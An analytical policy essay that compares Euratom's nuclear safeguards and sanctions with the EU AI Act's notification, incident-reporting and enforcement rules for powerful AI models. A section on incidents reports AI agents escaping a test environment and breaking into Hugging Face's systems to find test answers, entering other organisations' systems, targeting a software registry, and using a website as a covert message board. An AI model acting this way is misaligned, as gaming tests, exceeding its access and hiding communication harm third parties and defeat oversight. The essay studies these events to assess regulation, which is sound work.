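Her list ends there, but the same article describes the June 2021 warning to the operator that had written off nuclear material still on its site. She does not explain the omission. If the Commission issued that warning under Article 83, as seems likely, it has imposed nine sanctions, the latest after a gap of 15 years. In either case, the Commission has never withdrawn benefits or nuclear material from an operator.

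Sanctions are very rare relative to the number of plants. If the Commission supervised about 700 installations throughout 1990 to 2006, an installation's chance of being sanctioned in a given year was less than one in a thousand.

### Good compliance or blunt sanctions

One explanation is that operators mostly follow the rules. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, a paper on the Commission's enforcement practice, takes this view in its abstract, which says the Commission's powers under Articles 81 to 83 have ensured that no major diversion has been detected since 1958. The published decisions on Lingen, Dounreay and Sellafield are consistent with this, because the Commission found no diversion in any of them. Operators also have their own reasons to keep good accounts, since their material is valuable and governments can revoke their licences.

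The absence of detected diversions is weak evidence that the sanctions work. Euratom's inspectors do not routinely look for undeclared activity, so they could miss some diversions. Other authorities also put pressure on operators. At Lingen, the environment ministry of Lower Saxony ordered tighter security two months before the Commission imposed its sanction.

The other explanation is that the sanctions are too blunt to use. For most breaches the Commission has to choose between a letter and a drastic intervention that might shut down a plant or need the government's agreement. If this explanation is right, the Commission would overlook many breaches and punish most of the rest with a warning. At Dounreay, inspectors complained twice before the Commission took formal action. At Sellafield, the Commission took years to use its powers over the pond. The UK Atomic Energy Authority received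 warnings in 1992 and 2005, but these concerned different sites, and the unpublished Harwell decision may have involved different faults.

Judging how strictly the Commission enforced the rules requires the number of breaches as well as the number of sanctions. If inspectors found ten serious breaches between 1990 and 2006, eight sanctions would mean that the Commission punished most of them and that operators rarely broke the rules. If inspectors found 400, the Commission let 98 per cent go without a sanction.

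The most useful evidence would be a count of the breaches inspectors reported, graded by seriousness, with the time each operator took to correct them. If most operators corrected serious breaches within weeks of an inspector's complaint, the Commission would have had little need for sanctions. If the same breaches recurred at successive inspections, neither the complaints nor the threat of sanctions was working.

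The Commission's files on cases it dropped might show that officials did nothing because they considered a warning too weak and administration too harsh. Researchers could also compare Euratom plants with similar ones in a country where the safeguards authority can impose fines. If operators there corrected their accounts much faster, this would suggest that Euratom needs a sanction between a warning and administration. The comparison would have to allow for differences in how often inspectors visit and how strict the national safety regulator is.

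The known cases support the second explanation more strongly for one type of problem. Warnings and administration suited the faults at Lingen and Dounreay, which the operators could correct by changing their procedures and measurements. They were much less suited to the pond at Sellafield, where the fault was expensive to correct and the operator had tolerated it for years. The Commission had to turn to the government, and even a fine on the company would have been paid with public money.

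## France and the United Kingdom: military material, and Britain's departure from Euratom

Five of the eight sanctions on Mildenstein's list fell on operators in Britain or France, the only two countries with nuclear weapons that have belonged to Euratom. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige either country to admit inspectors to the plants involved. Euratom's inspectors could enter because the plants handled civil material in a member state, and the Euratom Treaty applies the same rules to civil material whether or not the state has nuclear weapons.

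### The same rules for civil material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the other parties must accept IAEA safeguards. The Euratom Treaty, which is eleven years older, makes no such division, and its Article 84 forbids discrimination in safeguards based on the material's intended use. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, takes this to mean that the safeguards chapter covers nuclear material in every member state alike. A French fuel factory must therefore give the Commission the same monthly reports and yearly counts as a German one.

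The same article exempts material for defence needs from safeguards while a plant is "specially" processing it for that purpose, and afterwards once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption covers submarine fuel as well as warheads.

France would probably not have joined Euratom without the exemption for military material. According to CVCE, some of the French high command opposed any supranational atomic body because military and civil work are so hard to separate. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran France's Atomic Energy Commission, was among those who wanted the military programme to come first.

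The European Commission's 2025 regulation limits the defence exemption to states with nuclear weapons, a restriction that Article 84 does not contain. The regulation defines "nuclear-weapon Member State" as France, so all nuclear material in the other 26 member states stays under safeguards.

The treaty exempts material from the moment special processing starts, while the regulation exempts material and plants that France has "assigned to meet defence requirements". If France assigned a tonne of uranium to submarine fuel in January and a factory started work on it in June, the uranium would stay under safeguards until June on a literal reading of the treaty, but would leave them in January under the regulation. In both cases, the French government decides what goes to defence, and the Commission cannot refuse.

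France cannot assign all its nuclear material to military use, however, because other countries supplied some of its uranium for peaceful use only. Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that France keeps to that condition.

### What the IAEA sees in France

France, the Community and the IAEA signed a separate safeguards agreement (published as INFCIRC/290) in July 1978, and it took effect in September 1981. It is a "voluntary offer agreement", in which a nuclear-weapon state places some of its civil activities under IAEA safeguards without being required to.

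France decides which activities to offer for IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA then selects facilities from that offer. Mildenstein explains that the Commission sends the IAEA reports on the civil material in the facilities the IAEA has designated, and that IAEA inspections in France are limited to specific civil installations. The Commission's own safeguards, by contrast, cover all of France's peaceful material.

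If France and Germany each had an identical civil fuel factory, both operators would file the same reports with Euratom in Luxembourg and receive its inspectors. The IAEA would have to apply safeguards to the German factory, because Germany has promised to accept them on all its material. It would inspect the French factory only if France had offered it and the IAEA had selected it.

France openly makes nuclear weapons, so the IAEA would learn too little from inspecting a French power station to justify the inspectors' time. Suppliers such as Canada still need to know that their uranium has stayed in civil use, and for most French plants only the Commission can check that.

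### Plants that do both kinds of work

The line between civil and military is easy to apply when each has its own buildings. Some French plants serve both, at the same time or in turn, and Article 39 of the European Commission's regulation sets out what happens there:

| Situation in France | What applies |
|---|---|
| Plant or material assigned to defence | Nothing in the regulation |
| Plant or material liable to be assigned to defence | Whatever the Commission and France agree |
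| Plant that alternates between civil material and material liable to be assigned to defence | The technical declaration and plant-specific rules, plus full accounting for the civil material |
| Plant that handles both at once, where France may restrict access for security reasons | The same, with exceptions for national security |

The second row matters most. It covers material "liable to be assigned", which is not yet military but might become so. The Commission and the French government negotiate how much of the regulation applies to this material, and how. Their agreement must let the Commission's inspectors apply safeguards to civil material and must include rules for plants being dismantled.

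A plant that alternates between civil and defence work has an accounting problem that an ordinary plant does not. For example, a factory might process civil uranium until 30 June and defence uranium for the rest of the year. If its books show 10,000 kilograms of civil uranium on 30 June and staff find 9,994, the other 6 kilograms are probably stuck in pipes and filters. In an ordinary plant, staff would recover much of this residue over the following months and include it in a later count. Here the defence work may flush it into a military batch while the inspectors are away. The plant's rules would have to settle who accounts for the 6 kilograms, perhaps by requiring a clean-out before each change.

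A plant that handles civil and military material at once is harder to check, because inspectors have to tell the two apart. If a lorry brings 500 kilograms of civil uranium and 200 kilograms for the navy, the ordinary shipping papers could reveal the military quantity. The regulation therefore allows the Commission and France to agree, case by case, that the plant shows inspectors other specific records instead. This keeps the military quantity secret, but the other records are weaker evidence, because someone at the plant might compile them for the inspectors, whereas shipping papers come from the transaction itself.

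Operators in France are also exempt from three duties that apply elsewhere: filing the general description of a nuclear site, announcing campaigns to process old waste, and reporting when conditioned waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium moves to a new location. Article 38 of the regulation links these duties to the Additional Protocol for the states without nuclear weapons. France has its own protocol with the IAEA, so the exemption makes sense.

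### The reactor at Greenwich

Article 84 deals only with safeguards. Other chapters, such as the one on protecting public health from radiation, have no defence clause. Those chapters covered military sites either in full or not at all, and nobody directly asked the Court of Justice to decide which until the 2000s.

Case C-61/03, which settled the question, concerned Jason, a very small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London. *TJCE* (Verdú Baeza, 2006), a commentary on the case law by a Spanish lecturer in international law, describes it as a 10-kilowatt machine inside a seventeenth-century building by Christopher Wren. The Ministry of Defence used it from 1962 to 1996 to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion.

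Article 37 of the treaty requires each member state to send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. Britain dismantled the Jason reactor without sending the data. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had told the Commission of its decision to close the reactor but refused to answer the Commission's later questions.

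The Commission argued that radiation from a naval reactor harms people just as radiation from a civil one does, and crosses borders as easily. According to the summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, the Commission's central point was that protecting the public from radiation is one indivisible objective, so it has to extend to every source.

Britain and France argued that the governments that signed the Euratom Treaty must have assumed it did not cover military activities. The same governments signed the treaty creating the European Economic Community on the same day in 1957, and that treaty contains clauses that let a state protect its defence interests. The Euratom Treaty has no equivalent. The two countries reasoned that the signatories would not have given up such protection without saying so, least of all for nuclear weapons.

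On 12 April 2005 the Court agreed with them. It cited the preamble's references to peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy, and reasoned that applying the treaty to military installations and research programmes could compromise essential defence interests. Because the treaty has no clause protecting those interests, the Court concluded that military activities fall outside it altogether. The Court dismissed the Commission's case and, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, ordered it to pay Britain's costs.

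Article 84 fits poorly with this reasoning. If military activity lay wholly outside the treaty, the founders had no need to exempt defence material from safeguards. The exemption in one chapter suggests they thought the other chapters might apply to such material. A defender of the ruling could answer that civil and military uses start with the same uranium, so the safeguards chapter needs a rule for when material passes from one use to the other, while the health chapter has less need of one. This answer is reasonable, but it does not show that the founders considered military waste.

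Leendert Geelhoed, the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, had recommended that it find against Britain but make an exception for information that would compromise essential national security. The Court chose a categorical rule over this compromise. The regulation takes much the same approach as Geelhoed to mixed plants in France, where the rules apply with exceptions for security.

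The dispute went beyond the Jason training reactor. In 2001 the British government told Parliament that the treaty did not apply to military activities (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 December 2001 vol 376 c11W*, 2001), but the Commission maintained that it did. In October 2004 the Commission formally warned Britain about waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield, the sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, complaining again that Britain had not submitted its disposal plans under Article 37 (Agence Europe, 2004). Six months later the Jason ruling removed the legal ground for this complaint.

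### The submarine at Gibraltar

The Commission had a second case before the Court, in which the facts favoured it much more. In May 2000 HMS Tireless, a British nuclear-powered submarine, arrived in Gibraltar with a leak in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed a year for repairs. The port was not approved for that kind of work, and the Royal Navy upgraded the port's classification when the submarine was already there.

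The new grade required a protection zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Most of the people in the zone lived in Spain, and Verdú Baeza writes that they had no emergency plan or information. The towns around the bay have more than 200,000 inhabitants. Environmental groups on both sides of the border complained to the Commission.

A 1989 EU directive on radiation emergencies requires governments to tell people in advance what to do if one happens. Britain replied that it had a public safety plan for Gibraltar that anyone could read in the public library. Verdú Baeza notes that Gibraltar has no public library as such, and that he looked in the libraries open to the public and did not find the plan. In its later replies Britain dropped this defence and relied only on the military exclusion.

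The Court had already decided Jason when it heard Case C-65/04, so the Commission had to explain why the submarine was different. It argued that the two duties cover different information. Data on military waste might let an expert work out the design of a reactor, but advice to stay indoors and close the windows reveals nothing about the design. Advocate General Geelhoed thought this argument had merit, and that Britain could have met its duty by posting the safety plan to the households at risk. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported his regret that people had not been informed. But he considered the Jason ruling too categorical to allow an exception, and he advised the Court to dismiss the case.

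The Court did so on 9 March 2006. A directive cannot apply more broadly than the treaty article it is based on, so if that article does not apply to military activities, neither does the directive. The only relevant fact was that the energy source was military, regardless of how sensitive the information was.

The Court added that the exclusion did not lessen the importance of protecting health, and that the EU's institutions might be able to act under the general European Community treaty instead. Verdú Baeza calls this a safety net, but it gave nobody in Gibraltar a right to the leaflet. France took part in the case on Britain's side. Verdú Baeza regrets that Spain, which often joins court cases involving Gibraltar, stayed out of this one. Without Spain, nobody argued about what a government owes the people across its border.

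Neither ruling changed much for safeguards, since Article 84 already exempted defence material. But they settled that the treaty doesn't cover military activities at all. Reports therefore go directly to the Commission only for civil activities, and a government that can show an activity is military need not tell the Commission anything about it under the treaty, even if disclosure would be harmless.

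### Britain builds its own system

Britain left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom rules continued to apply there until the end of that year. Britain then had to replace at once everything the Commission had been doing for its civil plants, from keeping the national account of nuclear material to answering to foreign suppliers.

Parliament had prepared by passing the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018. The Act let ministers make safeguards regulations for civil nuclear activity and made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already supervised safety and security at British nuclear sites, responsible for enforcing them. The regulations followed in 2019 and borrowed heavily from the Commission's 2005 regulation, so the main change for operators was that they reported to the ONR instead of the Commission.

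Replacing the agreements took more work because other parties had to sign them. Euratom was a party to Britain's old agreement with the IAEA, as it is to France's. In June 2018 Britain and the IAEA signed a two-party replacement, also a voluntary offer, and a new Additional Protocol. Britain also concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia and updated its agreement with Japan. These countries allow nuclear exports only under such agreements, so a gap in coverage could have stopped deliveries of fuel or parts.

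The Commission's inspectorate had been auditing nuclear ledgers for sixty years, while ONR had only a small safeguards office that worked alongside it. ONR then had to recruit and train inspectors and accountants. It also had to commission a database, the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System, to receive operators' reports and convert them into the form that the IAEA requires. The EU budget had spread the cost of one inspectorate and one database over all the member states, but Britain now needs both for its own plants alone.

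Time was the tightest constraint. Britain was originally due to leave in March 2019, and ONR told members of Parliament in 2017 that it could not match Euratom's standard by then. It planned to meet Britain's international obligations first and reach Euratom's standard later. The transition period and delays to Brexit gave it 21 more months. If Britain had left without a deal in March 2019, the new system would have started below Euratom's standard.

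### One delivery, before and after

Suppose a British factory receives 2,000 kilograms of uranium powder, enriched to 4 per cent, from a supplier in Germany.

In 2019 the British operator sent its report to the Commission, which could check it against the German supplier's report before reporting to the IAEA. The British government received only a copy.

Today the British operator sends the report to ONR, which keeps the national account and reports to the IAEA for the United Kingdom, as national authorities do in nearly every other country. The German supplier still reports to the Commission. Because the load exceeds one effective kilogram, the supplier must also give advance notice of the shipment, as it did when Britain was a member.

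| | Until the end of 2020 | Since January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the British operator's report | Commission | ONR |
| Reports to the IAEA | Commission | ONR |
| Has both the sender's and the receiver's figures | Commission | Neither authority, unless they exchange them |
| Can act against the operator | Commission, with four sanctions | ONR and the British courts |
| Can order the British government to correct a fault | Commission | Nobody outside Britain has an equivalent power |

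The third row describes a modest loss. The Commission used to find a mismatch in weight by comparing two entries in its own database, but now somebody has to ask another authority.

Britain may have gained in the fourth row. ONR can prosecute and also licenses the sites, so operators have good reason to take its letters seriously. Euratom had few sanctions between issuing a warning and placing an operator under administration.

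### The check that Britain lost

The last row of the table is the most serious. ONR, a British public body, can press Sellafield's operator hard, but it cannot order the government to act, as the Commission did over the old fuel pond in 2004, or take the government to the European Court of Justice.

The IAEA fills this gap only in part. In Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, it inspects only facilities that Britain has offered and the IAEA has chosen, so when Euratom's inspectors left, any civil plant the IAEA had not chosen lost its only international inspectors. If Germany left Euratom, it would need a national authority as Britain did, but the IAEA would still have to apply safeguards to all its civil nuclear material.

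How much this matters depends on the risk. Britain is very unlikely to take weapons material from a civil store, because it has a military stock and can openly withdraw civil material for defence. Poor accounting is a more realistic risk, and an outside body with legal powers over the government was useful against it, though slow.

ONR's system has been good enough for Britain's trading partners. Mildenstein's 2026 article in the bulletin lists the United Kingdom among the nine countries with a nuclear cooperation agreement in force with Euratom, so the Community is willing to trade nuclear material with a country it no longer inspects. That shows trust, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the ledgers. The IAEA's yearly conclusions do not settle this either, because for nuclear-weapon states they cover only the selected facilities. Better evidence would be how often ONR's reports reach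 Vienna late or need correcting, and how long Sellafield takes to fix a fault that ONR has found.

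## The EU AI Act: AI developers who notify the Commission directly

The EU introduced direct reporting for AI developers less than five years after British nuclear operators stopped reporting to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2025, companies that develop the most powerful AI models have had to notify the Commission themselves rather than through their governments. The notification rule does not entitle governments to a copy.

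The duty to notify the Commission comes from the EU AI Act. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027 or later. The amendments did not delay the rules for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's current official text of *Article 52*, which sets out the notification procedure, shows no amendments.

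### Which models count

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications, to train it.

Every developer of such a model has some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have more. Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons, from cyberattacks or from a model that escapes human control. The Act presumes systemic risk when the training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission says this threshold should capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make,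 and estimates that such a model costs tens of millions of euros to train.

Training computation is a convenient trigger for notification because a developer can work it out before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

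### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Take an invented Canadian company that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It has 20,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so together they perform 10^19. The run reaches the threshold after:

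10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

If the run starts on 1 March 2027, it passes the threshold on 12 March and ends on 27 April. If the company approved the plan on 1 February, it knew then that the model would pass the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before the run starts.

A company might claim that it could not be sure until the run had passed the threshold. It would then have until 26 March to notify the Commission, by which time more than 40 per cent of the computation would be done. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "it will be met". A company that planned a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later extended it would have a better excuse for notifying late.

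The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 prescribes no form, whereas a nuclear fuel factory must answer a forty-point questionnaire. The Commission provides an email address for developers.

The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Act in principle exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. A company that trained a huge model and kept it out of the EU could therefore argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

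### Contesting the classification

A developer can send arguments with its notice to show that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It might argue that the training run went wrong and produced a model far behind the leading ones. The developer has to prove its case, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not release the developer from its duties while it waits.

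The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria annexed to the Act, and it may update those criteria. It may designate a model if it discovers that the developer should have notified it, or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. The Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

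The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides no such reassessment for models classified because they met the computation threshold.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list gives rivals and researchers a modest check, because they can notice if a prominent model is missing.

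### What developers keep and what they send

All developers of general-purpose models must document how they made them. The 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with this and other duties. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Code's signatories complete a standard form before release and keep it for at least ten years. The form covers the model's design, its training data, and the energy and computation used.

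Signatories submit this form only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it. The Code, in the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and to cover only what is strictly necessary at the time.

Signatories that make models with systemic risk send some documents without being asked. The main one is a safety framework, which sets out when the company will test its models, what level of risk it will not accept and who is responsible. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, the company also submits a model report, which describes the risks it found, what it did about them and what outside evaluators concluded.

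If the Canadian company signs the Code, notifies on the last possible day and releases its model on 1 September, its calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company approves the run |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 March | The run starts |
| 12 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 March | Last day to confirm the safety framework |
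| 22 March | Last day to give the AI Office the full framework |
| 27 April | The run ends |
| 31 August | Last day to submit the model report |
| 1 September | Release |

The Act itself sets a fixed deadline only for the February notice. The deadlines for the framework and the model report come from the Code, and a company that has not signed the Code can show in other ways that it manages the risks. After release, signatories review the framework at least once a year and update the model report as the risks change.

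Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code, the deadline depends on the incident's severity, and developers must report one affecting critical infrastructure within two days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

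### Developers abroad and governments at home

Many of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the representative's job as verifying that the developer complies, holding copies of its documents and dealing with the AI Office and national authorities.

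Euratom's rule for foreign-owned plants is similar, but it applies to managers who have the uranium on site. An AI developer's representative in Dublin has copies of what the developer sent, while the computers, logs and engineers may all be in California. The Commission can write to the representative, but the representative cannot check much on its own.

National governments play a small part in supervising the models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the other systems. If a national authority needs a model's documentation to assess a product built on that model, under the Code it asks through the AI Office. Developers send incident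 reports to national authorities only "as appropriate". Governments therefore receive less information than they do under Euratom.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the main ones are to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

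The AI Office normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can do its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

Unlike Euratom, the AI Act provides for fines, with a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million.

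The fining procedure was still unfinished in the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

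### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

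One set of requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, while Mondaq gives that number for the second set alone. Either way, many companies had apparently not met a simple disclosure requirement a year after it took effect. Some had more time, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

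The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer the requests. dpa calls the requests binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that under the rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a request of that name, but it describes requests to model developers as legally binding. Nobody seems to have tested this, since Virkkunen says that the companies replied.

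### Incidents the Commission read about in the press

Incident reports were the harder test. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

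Direct reporting worked well at first. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel the companies to report.

Other incidents did not reach the Commission this way. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to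 exploit security flaws.

OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the duty covers only "serious" incidents and the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Each developer therefore makes the first judgment about its own incidents, and it has an interest in finding them not serious. Euratom's operators have less discretion, because they must report even a suspected loss of nuclear material.

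There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Hardwareluxx writes that experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents because the models were being tested before release. It also cites a Euronews report that a Commission official disagrees and says the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

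The official's reading makes sense for incidents that harm European companies, but an agent that broke out and attacked only American targets would be hard to describe as affecting the EU market. The Commission would then learn nothing from a failure that could soon happen in Europe too.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies did send reports, but that the Commission lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder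 to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As far as the public record shows, the Commission has spent four months asking questions and has not imposed a fine or restriction on a general-purpose model.

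GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies a further weakness in the EU's rules. They do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident, so the developer can be the main source of information about its own failure.

### Five points of comparison with Euratom

Both systems oblige companies to report to the Commission, but what the Commission can learn from the reports differs a great deal.

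| | Euratom | AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Holding or moving nuclear material, or planning a plant for it | A model that passes 10^25 FLOP, a designation or a serious incident |
| How often reports recur | Every month, with a physical count every year | One notice per model, then updates and incidents as they arise |
| Independent measurement | Inspectors take their own measurements | None of the computation, though the Commission can test the model |
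| Routine inspection | Yes | No |
| Onward reports to a world body | Monthly, to the IAEA | None |

**Triggers.** The AI Act can require notice before a training run begins, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. Euratom gives the Commission better information about holdings just below its limits. A laboratory with a few grams of plutonium still files a yearly list, so the Commission can see it approaching the limit for full reporting. An AI developer just under the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, sends no notice of its model's size. Euratom's unit, the effective kilogram, also weights uranium by enrichment, while the AI threshold counts all computation equally, however efficiently a developer uses it.

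Euratom is clearly stronger on regular reporting, because a nuclear operator that misses a monthly report is in breach. An AI developer sends no incident report if it has had no serious incidents, but also if it has overlooked an incident or decided that it was not serious. In the RubyGems case, the Commission could not tell from OpenAI's silence whether anything had happened.

A monthly account of the training computation would add little after a run ended, because the total would no longer change. People's use of the model and the behavior of its agents continue to change, and the Act relies on developers to monitor and report both.

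Only the developer calculates how much computation it used. If the Canadian company claimed that each chip had averaged 9 × 10^13 useful operations a second instead of 5 × 10^14, its total would come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could ask for the company's records, but only if it had some reason for suspicion. Nobody else declares the same run, whereas a shipment of uranium appears in both the sender's and the receiver's reports. A false entry for uranium also tends to produce a discrepancy when the material is later counted, which a false computation total does not.

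In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

The Commission can test a model to find out what it is able to do. This check may matter more than the FLOP count, because a model's capabilities indicate its danger more directly than the computation used to train it. The Code also provides for outside evaluators, but the Commission has had to call in experts to help decide how independent and qualified they must be.

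Euratom's inspectors visit plants every year whether or not they suspect anything. The AI Office has no equivalent programme. It asks developers questions and can carry out an evaluation if their answers are inadequate.

Staff numbers do not fully explain the difference. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Euratom has far more inspectors, but they cover hundreds of installations, while only a handful of companies make models above the threshold. Forty people could visit each company regularly if the law gave them that task. They would need different skills from Euratom's inspectors, though, because there is no agreed method for auditing a training run comparable to weighing uranium.

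**Onward reports.** Euratom is stronger on this point only because AI has no world body like the IAEA to receive reports. The EU would like some form of one. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Brussels is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Outside these five points, the AI Act is stronger than Euratom in some respects. It covers any company that sells a model in the EU, even one with no premises there, while Euratom's powers depend on a plant or material inside the Community. Its fines can grow with the size of the company. It also gives the Commission sources of information besides the company's reports to it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that every developer must publish a summary of its training data, and the same outlet's guide to reporting violations describes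 an anonymous channel for employees and a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An engineer who thinks a reported FLOP total is false can tell the AI Office anonymously.

The Act's toughest measure is limited because it only restricts access to the market. If the Commission bars an AI model from the EU, the developer loses its European customers but can still run the model on computers elsewhere. A nuclear plant that loses its material, by contrast, has to shut down. A ban on sales would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from models under internal test.

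## What would and would not carry over to an international registry of AI training runs

Under the AI Act, a developer's notice of a large training run goes only to the European Commission. Several researchers have proposed an international registry, or a body like the IAEA that could run one. Their proposals differ most in who would report the runs.

### Who would file

The most common proposal is for companies to report to their own governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with national laws under which a company notifies its government before starting one of the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced AI chips.

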